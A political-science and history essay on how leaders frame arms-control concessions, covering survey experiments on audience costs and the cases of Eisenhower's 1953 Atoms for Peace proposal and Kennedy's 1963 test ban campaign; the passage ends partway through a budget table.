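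A president can't build a new reputation in the weeks before a concession, but can seek support from people who already have the right one. In the 2006 experiment, some respondents read that the opposition party in Congress supported the president's decision, and others read that it sharply criticized it. Support helped more when it came from the party less inclined to favor peace. A Democratic president who stayed out did 9 points better when Republicans supported the decision than when they criticized it. For a Republican president who stayed out, Democratic support rather than criticism made a difference of only 2 points.

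The 9-point figure combines the president's gain from an endorsement with the loss avoided by not being attacked, because no group read that the opposition kept quiet. A president who persuades a few critics to stay silent might get part of the benefit more easily than by winning an endorsement.

The 2008 experiment produced a similar pattern, with one odd result. Republican support raised approval of a Democrat who stayed out from 33 to 43 percent, but approval of a Republican who stayed out was 41 percent when Democrats criticized the decision and 27 percent when they supported it. Trager and Vavreck suggest that a president's own voters, who already dislike the decision, may dislike it more once the other party praises it. If so, praise from doves could hurt a hawk who concedes. Trager and Vavreck treat their explanation as conjecture, because the groups were small and the larger 2006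 experiment did not show this effect.

Kreps and colleagues reached a related conclusion about arms treaties with a mathematical model in which a hawkish specialist's endorsement persuades less informed senators. Trager and Vavreck's survey results suggest that ordinary people also give more weight to support from an unlikely source, though a survey of the public can't test how senators respond to one another.

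### How the effects compare

The main results on words, reputation and support are these.

| What changed in the story | Study | Result | Benefit to the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier threat was vague, not specific | Trager and Vavreck | 25% approved, against 16% | 9 points |
| President explained the decision afterwards | Trager and Vavreck | No smaller penalty | None found |
| New information and expert agreement | Levy and colleagues | 65% approved, against 29% | 36 points |
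| President was a hawk, not a dove | Mattes and Weeks | Disapproval rose 12 points, against 35.4 | 23 points |
| Republicans supported a Democrat who stayed out, instead of criticizing | Trager and Vavreck | Higher approval | 9 points |
| Democrats supported a Republican who stayed out, instead of criticizing | Trager and Vavreck | Higher approval | 2 points |

The figures in the last column can't be ranked against each other because Mattes and Weeks measured disapproval, while the other figures are for approval, and a respondent can leave one group without joining the other. The decisions also differ. Most people would see failing to rescue an invaded country after promising to do so as worse than withdrawing troops from the Arctic, so a good explanation has more damage to repair in the first case.

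Comparisons within a single study are safer. Trager and Vavreck found that the wording of the earlier threat and the stance of the opposition both made a difference, but they detected no effect from the president's later explanation. This fits the expectation that people want to know whether a decision is sound and learn little about that from the person who made it. It also suggests that a leader who may one day want to hold back should be careful about promises made years earlier.

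The figures are discouraging for a dovish president. If we set aside the cautions above and apply both the 23-point disadvantage and the 9-point gain from Republican support to the same president, the endorsement would make up less than half of the difference. Evidence that the concession was safe might make up the rest, but the president would first have to convince people of it.

None of the presidents in these stories claimed that holding back was a sign of strength, so the experiments did not directly test the effect of that claim. Reputation and outside confirmation both had large effects, and a claim of strength would need to have a further effect on people who already knew who was conceding and who agreed.

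### What a survey leaves out

In most of these experiments, nobody argues with the president. When Trager and Vavreck told respondents that the opposition had criticized the decision, they didn't say what the criticism was. In real politics, opponents would question the new information, produce their own experts and repeat the old promise on television. Trager and Vavreck acknowledge that the reactions of the opposition and the media probably give presidents less control over audience costs than the experiment's results imply.

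Opponents could lower a president's approval considerably by convincing people that the explanation is an excuse. Suppose the president in the study by Levy and colleagues cites new information, and people who think it is an excuse judge the president as harshly as people who heard no explanation. Then 29 percent of them would approve, compared with 65 percent of those who believe the explanation. Overall approval would be 47 percent if opponents convinced half the public, and 38 percent if they convinced three quarters. About 61 percent of the public would have to believe the explanation for the president to do as well as one who stayed out from the start and said nothing. Actual approval could be lower than these figures, since people who think they have caught a lie may be angrier than people who heard no explanation.

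The stories are also short. Every respondent learns in a minute or two what the president promised, what the president did and what happened, and answers while the details are fresh. Someone following the news might hear about the decision but not the promise, or about neither, much as most Americans heard little about New START. Because an experiment measures how the facts affect people who know them, and most of the public does not, it will tend to exaggerate both the penalty for conceding and the benefit of a good argument.

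Respondents do not always resemble the electorate either. In Levy and colleagues' sample, 86 percent were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults, and 47 percent had finished college, compared with 30 percent. The researchers found similar results when they repeated their analysis within groups such as men, women and people with more or less education, which is somewhat reassuring. But a sample like that includes few people who remember the Cold War, and they might respond differently to a proposal to hold back in an arms race.

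Approval in a survey also doesn't translate easily into a leader's chances of staying in power. Trager and Vavreck cite Chiozza and Goemans (2004), who studied how long leaders actually stayed in office. Democratic leaders who won a war did not last longer than those who lost one, and neither did those who stayed out of a crisis. Yet survey respondents clearly prefer victory to defeat. Leaders may choose wars that will not hurt them much even if they lose, or foreign crises may have little influence on elections. In either case, a 20-point drop in approval of how a president handled one crisis would be less dangerous to the president than it looks.

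For arms control, the more serious problem is that these experiments survey the public, while treaties need the Senate's approval. To get it, a president has to win over particular senators, usually from the other party. A 9-point rise in national approval might make it politically safer for a hesitant senator to support a treaty, but the rise could come entirely from states whose senators already support it. Unlike survey respondents, senators can also ask for something in return for their votes, such as a new bomber program. None of these experiments compares the effect of such a concession with that of a good speech.

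## Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, 1953

On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. Most members of Congress who commented on the speech, known as Atoms for Peace, liked it, as did newspapers and ministers abroad. Eisenhower seems to have presented restraint as strength with almost no political damage at home, but private records from the same weeks suggest that this was simply because he had offered to give up very little.

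### From candor to an offer

In November 1952 the United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device, which drew much of its energy from fusing hydrogen and was about 500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A week after Eisenhower's election, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, secretly briefed him on the test, according to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Eisenhower replied that there was no need "for us to build enough destructive power to destroy everything." He also objected to telling the public anything about the test.

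These two instincts came into conflict in February 1953, when Eisenhower read a report by a panel of State Department consultants. The panel was chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. It expected the Soviet Union to have enough weapons within five or ten years to destroy American society beyond recovery, even if the United States always had more. It recommended "a policy of candor toward the American people," including figures on the number of weapons and how fast it was growing. The panel thought Americans were in more danger of complacency than of hysteria.

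Defense Secretary Charles Wilson thought candor would simply frighten people. Eisenhower was drawn to the idea of candor but kept narrowing it, and in May he decided that official statements should not mention thermonuclear weapons. He asked C. D. Jackson, an adviser and magazine editor who had written for his campaign, to draft a speech. Every draft turned into a description of mass death. Eisenhower didn't think frightened people could understand the subject intelligently.

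By September the plan, called Operation Candor, had grown into a series of seven television programs. *The Cabinet*, a press article from the time, reported that Eisenhower was to open the series by disclosing secret information about the American and Soviet atomic positions. Leaks like this one and repeated contradictory statements by officials about how close the Soviet Union was to a hydrogen bomb helped kill the series.

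The confusion followed a Soviet test on August 12. American scientists found that the explosion had involved thermonuclear reactions. They had no firm evidence of a true hydrogen bomb, but newspapers reported one. Hewlett and Holl note that the test strengthened both sides of the argument within the government. Supporters of candor could argue that there was now less to hide from Moscow, and opponents that the remaining secrets mattered more.

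Eisenhower wanted to offer something hopeful alongside the bad news. In September he passed on an idea that came to him on vacation, that the United States and the Soviet Union might each give the United Nations "X Kilograms" of fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor. The idea went to Jackson and to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had been quietly working against Candor. Strauss saw little use in it at first, but then wrote a plan based on it. He insisted that any proposal be clearly advantageous to the United States, benefit it even if the Soviet Union refused, and not depend on Soviet good faith.

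Strauss's plan nevertheless called for more restraint than the speech did. He proposed closing all uranium and thorium mines for ten years and shutting down every reactor that produced plutonium, except one in each country for research isotopes. Each nuclear power would also deliver a fixed monthly amount of material to a world agency, which might dilute it and store it in underground tanks on a remote island. The speech kept the agency and the contributions but left out the closures, which would have held back weapons production on both sides.

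Jackson assembled the final text from the grim statistics of the Candor drafts, a State Department survey of the world's trouble spots, and Strauss's version of the pool. Wilson and his deputy attacked the fifth draft at the end of November. Winston Churchill read a later draft at a conference in Bermuda and asked for only small changes. Eisenhower was still editing the speech on the flight to New York.

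The drafters had reason to worry about how an offer to Moscow would sound. In late November Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for Communists in the government, gave a broadcast that Jackson took as a declaration of war on Eisenhower. On December 3, after a former congressional aide accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, Eisenhower ordered "a blank wall" between the physicist and all secret information. He reviewed the speech with his advisers the same morning.

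### The order of the argument

Eisenhower began his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (Eisenhower Library, 1953) by describing American strength. He told delegates that the United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. He said the growing American stockpile, which increased daily, held many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War, and that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps could all use these weapons.

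Eisenhower then warned that the Soviet Union had the bomb too, and that other countries would eventually learn how to make it. The United States still had "a great quantitative advantage," but no advantage in numbers could prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. He promised that the American response would be "swift and resolute," but said that stopping there would mean accepting the probable destruction of civilization.

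These two passages support restraint in different ways. The lead implies that the country can safely hold back, while the danger implies that more bombs would add little safety. Oppenheimer had made the second argument in *Foreign Affairs* that summer, writing that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would be little comfort once the Russians had their two-thousandth. Taken seriously, that argument supports ending the build-up, but Eisenhower used it to introduce a much smaller step.

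Before proposing that step, he defended his diplomatic record, listing Western requests for talks on Germany, Austria and Korea, and accepted the General Assembly's recent suggestion that the main powers seek a solution to the arms race in private. Under his plan, governments would contribute material to the pool "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence," in small quantities at first. The new agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. Eisenhower said he would submit such a plan to Congress "with every expectation of approval."

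Eisenhower combined several familiar frames. He claimed a lead, appealed to an interest in survival that Americans shared with everyone else, and publicly pressed Soviet leaders by saying that their country must take part. His treatment of verification was less usual. He presented the pool as better because countries could start it without a worldwide inspection system, the issue that had stalled earlier talks. This was reasonable, because the agency could weigh the material it received. But nobody would check the material that each country kept, so the pool could not show whether either side was slowing down.

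### What was on offer

In *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower (10 December 1953)*, Eisenhower (1953) recorded his reasons for the speech two days after giving it. One was that the United States could give the proposed atomic energy agency more material than the Soviet Union did and still end up relatively stronger.

Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of fissionable material and the Soviet Union has 100. If the United States gives 150 and the Soviet Union gives 50, they are left with 850 and 50, and the American lead grows from 10 to 1 to 17 to 1, even though the United States gave three times as much. The lead grows whenever the United States gives a smaller share of its stock than the Soviet Union does. Starting from a lead of 10 to 1, the United States could contribute up to ten times as much as the Soviet Union without reducing that ratio.

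An offer like this is barely restraint and hardly a concession, since accepting it would leave the rival further behind. That advantage would have been a good argument to use on skeptics at home, but it also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse. This may be why Eisenhower kept the argument to his diary and left the ratio of contributions to later talks.

In 1960 Eisenhower decided to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union stop producing fissionable material for weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he overruled his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, arguing that a cutoff would preserve the American edge, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and open Soviet territory to inspectors. The Soviets also saw that a cutoff would favor the Americans. The Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* includes the response of the Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, who asked why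 his country should accept a halt when the Americans had been producing these materials for five years longer.

The best evidence on what Eisenhower meant to give up in 1953 comes from a quarrel three weeks after the speech. In *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*, Jackson reported that State and Defense department officials disagreed about what the speech committed the United States to. Robert Bowie of the State Department believed that the United States was now prepared to negotiate atomic disarmament without waiting for cuts in conventional forces. Frank Nash of the Defense Department answered that this would be close to suicide. American plans relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies, and a purely nuclear deal would leave the United States weaker than the Soviet Union.

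Jackson told them that Eisenhower had never intended purely atomic disarmament or thought of interfering with "the planned build-up of our military atomic situation." Jackson had a motive to calm the Defense Department, but he was writing to Eisenhower, who knew his own intentions and could have corrected him. On December 31, Eisenhower backed the next steps that Jackson had recommended (Eisenhower, 1953, *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*).

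The American nuclear build-up continued after the speech. A week later, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that American forces would rely more on air power and atomic weapons and less on manpower. According to *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019), Strauss told colleagues that Atoms for Peace would not soon take precedence over "Atoms for War." The American stockpile grew from roughly 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, according to declassified government totals. Eisenhower had told the United Nations that his plan would "begin to diminish" the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, but small gifts of uranium could not have done so at that rate of production.

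### Reception and cost

The fullest contemporary survey of reactions is the January issue of the Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1954). The federation's support for the proposal may have influenced its judgment that most comments in Congress were favorable, but the federation also recorded the hostile ones. Sterling Cole, the Republican chairman of the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, promised to do everything in his power to win approval. Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, praised the speech, as did two former chairmen of the Atomic Energy Commission.

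Critics objected to the speech for different reasons. Carl Durham, a Democrat on Cole's committee, warned that it would be hard to convince Congress that the pool was not "some form of a foreign give-away program." Another Democrat, Senator Pat McCarran, thought the speech dwelt too much on fear and offered too little of a program. The *New York Daily News* quoted a former security official who thought many atomic scientists would be delighted to help Russia "grab the world atomic stockpile." On the left, the *New Republic* objected that Eisenhower was silently abandoning the United Nations plan for controlling atomic weapons.

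McCarran's reaction weakens the claim that Eisenhower's opening display of strength quieted the critics. He heard the president list the most destructive arsenal in history and came away with an impression of fear. Durham objected to the transfer of material, a concern that the small size of the first contributions answered at least partly but a show of confidence could not.

Abroad, *Le Monde*, whose Washington correspondent was usually hard on the administration, wrote that Eisenhower had restored American prestige in half an hour. Soviet commentators first accused him of threatening atomic war. In a friendlier official reply on December 21, Moscow agreed to private talks but wanted them to consider a pledge by all parties not to use atomic or hydrogen weapons. The columnist Walter Lippmann noticed a shift, since the Soviet government had previously insisted on banning the manufacture and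 possession of the weapons as well. Moscow was still asking the United States to give up something valuable, because the American plan for war in Europe depended on being able to use these weapons. Washington repeated that it would accept no ban without effective guarantees.

The passage of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is weak evidence of how legislators judged Eisenhower's offer to Moscow, because some of them cared mainly about patents and private profits. American law had restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with close allies, as Eisenhower explained to Churchill in Bermuda (Eisenhower Foundation, 1953). The new act, which he signed on August 30, 1954, allowed more civilian cooperation with other countries and let private companies build reactors. Congress had been considering such changes before the speech, and critics had already called them a giveaway to American corporations.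 In January 1954, the Federation of American Scientists thought that Eisenhower's proposal had made the bill more urgent and might make it easier to pass.

The Senate's 1957 debate on the agency's statute is a closer test. Some conservatives opposed the statute, including John Bricker, an Ohio senator from Eisenhower's party. The Senate approved it that June by more than the necessary two-thirds, on condition that any later amendment come back to the Senate for consent. The condition protected the Senate's powers and required little of Eisenhower.

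The proposal may even have helped Eisenhower at home. In October 1956, the month before he won re-election, he included it in a list of his efforts for peace, in a statement held in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human-rights organization. He is unlikely to have campaigned on it if he expected voters to punish him for it.

### Persuasion or a real opening

Some historians and scholars of rhetoric read the speech as a Cold War move meant to impress the world and embarrass Moscow. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. Strauss had insisted on a proposal that would still be useful if the Soviet Union turned it down. Jackson wrote that Moscow had given almost the only reply it could without admitting that it had been "hopelessly trapped." In the same memorandum he proposed leaking news of a task force at work on the plan, finding a foreign diplomat to attack the Soviet reply, and building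 a power reactor in West Berlin, where the effect would be "absolutely electrifying." A government paper from the Eisenhower years, also in ICAAD's archive, listed as an advantage that worldwide acclaim had made the plan harder for the Soviets to sabotage than Baruch's had been.

The Eisenhower Library instead presents him as a man who felt a moral duty to warn the world and to find some good use for the atom. Evidence supports this reading too. The hydrogen bomb had troubled Eisenhower since his first briefing. He kept returning to the speech after his defense secretary opposed it, the Soviet test made openness look riskier, and the press declared Candor dead. He had easier ways to win a propaganda victory if that was all he wanted.

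The two readings are compatible, and Eisenhower probably had both motives. He could sincerely hope that a small joint project would build enough trust for larger agreements, and also want a project that left the United States ahead if it didn't. Jackson described the pool similarly, as a possible sign of a new Soviet spirit on which later arrangements might build. He also pointed out that the press had overlooked half of Eisenhower's proposal, the offer of private talks on the arms race. That offer came before the pool in the speech, and the pool was partly meant to make the talks seem real.

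That neglected half is the best place to look for a willingness to concede, and the part for which the government was least prepared. When talks with the Soviet ambassador were due to open on January 11, 1954, the State and Defense departments had only just stopped arguing heatedly about whether nuclear cuts were open to negotiation. Eisenhower's sincerity is hard to test because he never had to choose between an agreement and the build-up.

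### A cost that critics overlooked

The lasting objection to Atoms for Peace is that it helped other countries towards the bomb. Soviet officials raised it early, in response to the American proposals. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so more civilian reactors would mean more material for weapons. American officials replied that safeguards could keep civilian material out of weapons, but Touran's notes on the official history show that they had private doubts. Some thought it might be impossible to inspect plants that handled used fuel in liquid form, and one task force conceded that any large and determined country could build an arsenal.

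Critics of Atoms for Peace later used India as their main example. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

Defenders of Atoms for Peace point to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It began work in 1957 with a mandate to promote nuclear power and discourage the spread of weapons, and it later played an important part in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. They argue that knowledge of reactors would have spread anyway, and with fewer inspections if the agency had not existed. Nobody can test that claim, but it is weaker for countries that got their first reactor and first trained engineers through the program than for those that could have built reactors without help.

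This objection had strikingly little to do with the domestic debate of 1953. The *Daily News* feared that Moscow would seize the pool, and most critics were worried about helping the Soviet Union. But the material and training that turned out to matter went mostly to friendly or neutral governments, over many years, under agreements that Americans could read about at the time.

### Which outcome it was

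By the four-outcome test, Atoms for Peace belongs mainly with the cases in which a leader conceded nothing. Eisenhower offered an amount of material he could choose himself, on terms he expected to improve the American position. He slowed no weapons program, and his offer, unlike Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests ten years later, did not require the armed forces to stop anything they were doing.

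Compensation does not explain why the proposal was so easy to make either. The Defense Department got its new weapons, but they were already planned before anyone thought of the pool. Nor was this concealment in the usual sense, because there was no hidden concession. Eisenhower mentioned in the speech that the stockpile was growing, but Jackson's assurance that the planned goals would stand was marked secret. The public therefore could not see how fully the build-up would continue and how small the sacrifice was, which hawks would have been glad to hear.

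The display of strength may still have reassured listeners who would otherwise have mistaken a modest proposal for a dangerous one, and Eisenhower, as a former general, could make it believably. But the record shows no critic who changed his mind after hearing it. Wilson's deputy, Roger Kyes, dropped his opposition between November 30 and December 3, but that was before the speech, and Hewlett and Holl do not say why.

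A real concession would probably have met more resistance. A few words that might have implied nuclear cuts angered Nash in December, and only a secret assurance that no such cuts were coming quieted him. If Eisenhower had offered to close the mines and plutonium reactors, as Strauss had suggested in September, he could not have given that assurance.

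## Kennedy's American University speech and the 1963 test ban

Eisenhower's uranium pool required nothing of the American military, but ten years later John F. Kennedy's Limited Test Ban Treaty stopped it from conducting tests it valued. The treaty, which American, British and Soviet negotiators initialed in July 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it on September 24 by 80 votes to 19. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits Kennedy with convincing "a fearful public and a divided Senate," and the best-known part of that effort is the speech he gave at American University in Washington on June 10. But by the time the Senate voted, Kennedy had changed the treaty he was proposing and his argument for it, and he had promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a vigorous program of underground tests.

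### A speech about attitudes

In *American University Commencement Address* (1963), Kennedy said that total war made no sense once great powers had large nuclear forces that could survive an attack. He therefore called peace "the necessary, rational end of rational men." He granted that the country had to spend billions of dollars a year on weapons it hoped never to use, but said that idle stockpiles were neither the only nor the most efficient way to keep the peace. The modest peace he proposed would come from a series of agreements that served everyone's interests, and would not require nations to love one another or human nature to change.

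He then asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes toward peace, the Soviet Union, the Cold War and freedom at home. The Council on Foreign Relations considers the speech significant for asking Americans to rethink their relationship with the Soviet Union. The request was politically risky because it implied that Americans were partly responsible for the state of the Cold War. Kennedy protected himself by treating blind suspicion as a Soviet failing. He quoted a Soviet military text that accused the United States of preparing for war, called such claims baseless, and warned Americans not to make the same mistake. He also called communism repugnant and blamed world tension mainly on the Communist drive to impose a system on others.

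Kennedy based his appeal to shared interests on what each country could lose. At least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and he compared the damage to their territory with the destruction of the United States east of Chicago. He warned that in another total war both countries would be the main targets, and everything they had built would be destroyed within 24 hours. He argued that even hostile nations keep treaties that serve their own interests, so an agreement did not have to depend on Soviet goodwill.

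Unlike Eisenhower in 1953, Kennedy gave no figures for American weapons and never said that the United States was ahead. He described strength mainly as self-control, saying that American forces were "disciplined in self-restraint" and that the country had no need to jam foreign broadcasts. Opponents could not rebut this argument by disputing the nuclear balance, but it gave doubtful voters no evidence that a test ban would be safe. It relied on the president's word alone, as did the explanation that failed in Trager and Vavreck's experiment.

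In a 2014 article, the rhetoric scholars Denise Bostdorff and Shawna Ferris read the speech as a ceremonial address that tried to make peace seem possible. If that was Kennedy's aim, a Senate vote three months later is a harsh test of whether he succeeded, because attitudes toward peace usually change slowly.

### What the June pledge stopped

Near the end of the speech, just before his pledge on atmospheric tests, Kennedy announced that talks on a comprehensive test ban would soon begin in Moscow.

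The pledge interrupted very little testing. Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, date the last American atmospheric test to November 4, 1962, seven months before the speech. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) also lists four joint U.S.-British surface tests in 1963. Norris and Cochran count 98 tests in 1962, the most in any year, and another 29 through June 1963. They attribute the rush to the weapons laboratories' expectation of a halt.

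The weapons laboratories still had plenty of test results to study when Kennedy spoke, so his pledge would constrain them only when they wanted another series of atmospheric tests. Goldwater and Hosmer attacked the announcement as weak even though it required little immediate sacrifice.

### Moscow's response and Etzioni's inference

Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government soon stopped jamming the Voice of America, the American government's foreign broadcaster. Premier Nikita Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt. On July 2 Khrushchev offered a test ban that excluded underground tests, which set aside the long dispute over how many inspections each side would allow.

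In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the months from June to November 1963 as a real-life trial of the theory that a government can lower tension by making small friendly gestures and inviting its rival to match them. Kennedy stopped atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop making strategic bombers. The two governments then agreed on a direct communications line, the test ban and, in the fall, a sale of American wheat. Etzioni concluded that the gestures had eased tension and opened the way to negotiation, much as the theory predicted. He acknowledged that the gestures were mostly psychological. The United States had just finished a large round of tests and did not need another soon, and the Soviet Union was probably going to phase out the bombers anyway.

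Etzioni's inference is open to several objections. He studied one sequence of events and had no evidence of what would have happened without the speech. Even before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev had reasons to want an agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, both governments were eager to ease tensions after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept some inspections, and the two sides then argued over the number. Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China also made better relations with the West more attractive. The most serious problem for Etzioni is that Kennedy could announce the Moscow talks on June 10 only because Khrushchev had already agreed to them.

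Etzioni's theory is mainly about how a rival responds, not how voters or senators do. The speech could still have reduced Kennedy's political risk indirectly if it helped to produce a treaty, since a halt that binds both sides is easier to defend than a promise by one.

### The July address

Kennedy spoke to the country on television on July 26, the day after the negotiators finished. In *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he gave four reasons to support the treaty. It could reduce tension, protect people from radioactive fallout, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and make the United States more secure. Three of these would have fitted easily into the June speech. The bigger difference was that he spent more time on safety and on what the treaty did not restrict.

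Kennedy told viewers that the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, halt the production of weapons or restrict their use in war. Underground tests could continue, and any country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The treaty prohibited only tests that the United States could detect by itself, so it needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Kennedy credited the agreement to Western patience and American resolve in Berlin and Cuba, and mentioned that Eisenhower had proposed a limited ban in 1959.

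Kennedy now warned Americans against complacency instead of asking them to examine their own attitudes. He said Communists were still trying to exploit weakness around the world, and that nothing could do more damage than believing peace had already arrived. Although he had announced a one-sided pledge in June, he now stressed that the treaty was "not a unilateral moratorium." Between the two speeches he had visited West Berlin, where he invited anyone who thought the West could work with the Communists to come to the city.

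The treaty had also narrowed. At American University in June, Kennedy had asked for a ban on all tests. In July he told viewers that he still wanted one, but that the Soviet government would not accept the inspections it required. The senators who voted in September therefore never had to decide on a complete ban.

Kennedy also said that the treaty reflected "no concessions either to or by the Soviet Union." Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests, so the agreement could still be useful to Moscow, although his description might have made it sound worthless there. The claim was harder to reconcile with what his own military advisers believed.

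### What the Joint Chiefs believed

In a secret paper of August 12, *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out four conditions for an acceptable ban.

- The Soviet Union should have no important lead in weapons technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful cheating should not seriously change the military balance.
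- The United States should be able to withdraw easily.
- If a treaty fell short of the first two conditions, it should bring enough advantages elsewhere to make up for it.

The Chiefs themselves said the treaty fell short of the first. They judged that the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons and in knowledge of their effects, that the two countries were about even in the middle range, and that the United States was probably ahead in small battlefield weapons. Without atmospheric tests, the United States could not overtake the Soviet lead in large weapons, while the Soviet Union could eventually catch up in small ones by testing underground.

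The Chiefs supported the treaty because they thought these losses were tolerable. They had never much wanted the largest bombs, and they considered the United States clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. They thought Soviet cheating would bring only minor gains. They also hoped the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, which they counted as a military benefit.

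In the terms used here, the treaty was a small concession. Kennedy's handling of the gap in large weapons is a clear example of framing. He admitted on television that the Soviets had tested more powerful bombs, but gave viewers a reason to discount this advantage by explaining that the United States had deliberately chosen smaller and more mobile weapons. The Chiefs largely agreed with this reasoning in private.

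The Chiefs' most serious reservation was that "a euphoria in the West" would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defense. Kennedy had asked the public in June to take a less hostile view of the Cold War, and the more people agreed with him, the more reason the Chiefs had to worry. Reassuring the public can therefore make it harder to satisfy the military.

Their support depended on four safeguards:

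- an aggressive and continuing program of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

### The campaign for the Senate

A limited ban already had substantial support before the June speech. On May 27, Senators Thomas Dodd and Hubert Humphrey introduced a resolution, backed by more than 30 senators, calling for an end to tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. Dodd had been a leading critic of a comprehensive ban, so his support suggests that leaving out underground tests was enough to win over some skeptics.

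The speech drew little public response. In the following week the White House received fewer than 1,000 letters about it, nearly all friendly, and more than 28,000 about a bill on freight rates. In early August, mail to Congress was heavily against the treaty. A private Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped to organize with Kennedy's encouragement, bought advertisements and recruited business leaders, clergy and scientists. In Harris polls, about half of the public gave a ban unqualified support in July, and about four fifths approved of the treaty in September. The two measures are not strictly comparable, and even if the rise was real, most of it came weeks after the June speech, while the public was also hearing from the citizens' committee, the military and Kennedy on television.

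On August 8 Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate. Time's *To Govern Is to Choose* printed extracts from his message, in which he assured senators that "This treaty is the whole agreement" and that the negotiators had reached no other understanding. He had some reason to expect senators to ask about side deals, although they did not know that he had helped end the Cuban crisis with a secret promise about missiles in Turkey.

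Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was the most forceful opponent at the hearings. He told senators that ratification would give away the country's future safety and that the ban would hold back missile defenses. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nation's bombers and long-range missiles, also opposed the treaty. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force member of the Joint Chiefs, joined the other chiefs in supporting it but said he would probably have opposed it if the government had not already signed.

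Other witnesses gave senators the evidence about safety that Kennedy's June speech lacked. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a page of the Senate debate in the CIA's files, records a senator saying that all but one of the committee's witnesses believed the United States had nuclear superiority. Eisenhower, a Republican and former general, also backed the treaty, but wanted the government to state that the treaty did not limit the president's right to use nuclear weapons in war.

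Two senior Democrats, Richard Russell and John Stennis, remained opposed. Russell chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Stennis led its subcommittee on military preparedness. On September 9 the Senate party leaders, Democrat Mike Mansfield and Republican Everett Dirksen, visited Kennedy and suggested that he put his assurances in writing.

Kennedy replied the next day in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), giving eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances." Four covered the Joint Chiefs' safeguards, and a fifth met Eisenhower's request. In the others, he promised action if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty, denied that East Germany would gain recognition by signing it, and promised continued work on nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as excavation. He presented the assurances as a restatement of what officials had already told the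 Senate's committees.

The Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Dirksen had announced his support while the letter was still on its way, and that he expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" in calming some senators' fears. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* calls the assurances "instrumental" in winning Dirksen's support, and with it the Senate's. Both accounts could be right, since Dirksen had helped to arrange the letter and knew roughly what it would contain. He may also have decided earlier and wanted something to show hesitant colleagues.

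Kennedy pressed for approval again on September 12. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), he described the treaty as a "small step towards peace" and praised Mansfield's and Dirksen's speeches in its favor. The Senate rejected Goldwater's proposal to delay the treaty until the Soviet Union withdrew its forces from Cuba. Eleven Democrats and eight Republicans voted against the treaty on September 24.

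### What the safeguards cost

The government began funding its promises within weeks. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963) records a closed hearing on October 31. The Atomic Energy Commission planned to raise its operating budget for weapons by $94.6 million, to $783 million. It would spend an extra $109.8 million on underground tests and on readiness for atmospheric ones, and save $15.1 million elsewhere in the weapons program. It also asked for $17.9 million to build 12 new facilities, the most expensive of which was a $5.9 million radiochemistry building at the Livermore laboratory in California.

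The Defense Department paid for much of the rest. The Office of the Historian's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* gives the department's share for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Fiscal year 1964 | Proposed for 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Underground tests | $9.5 million | $22.6 million |
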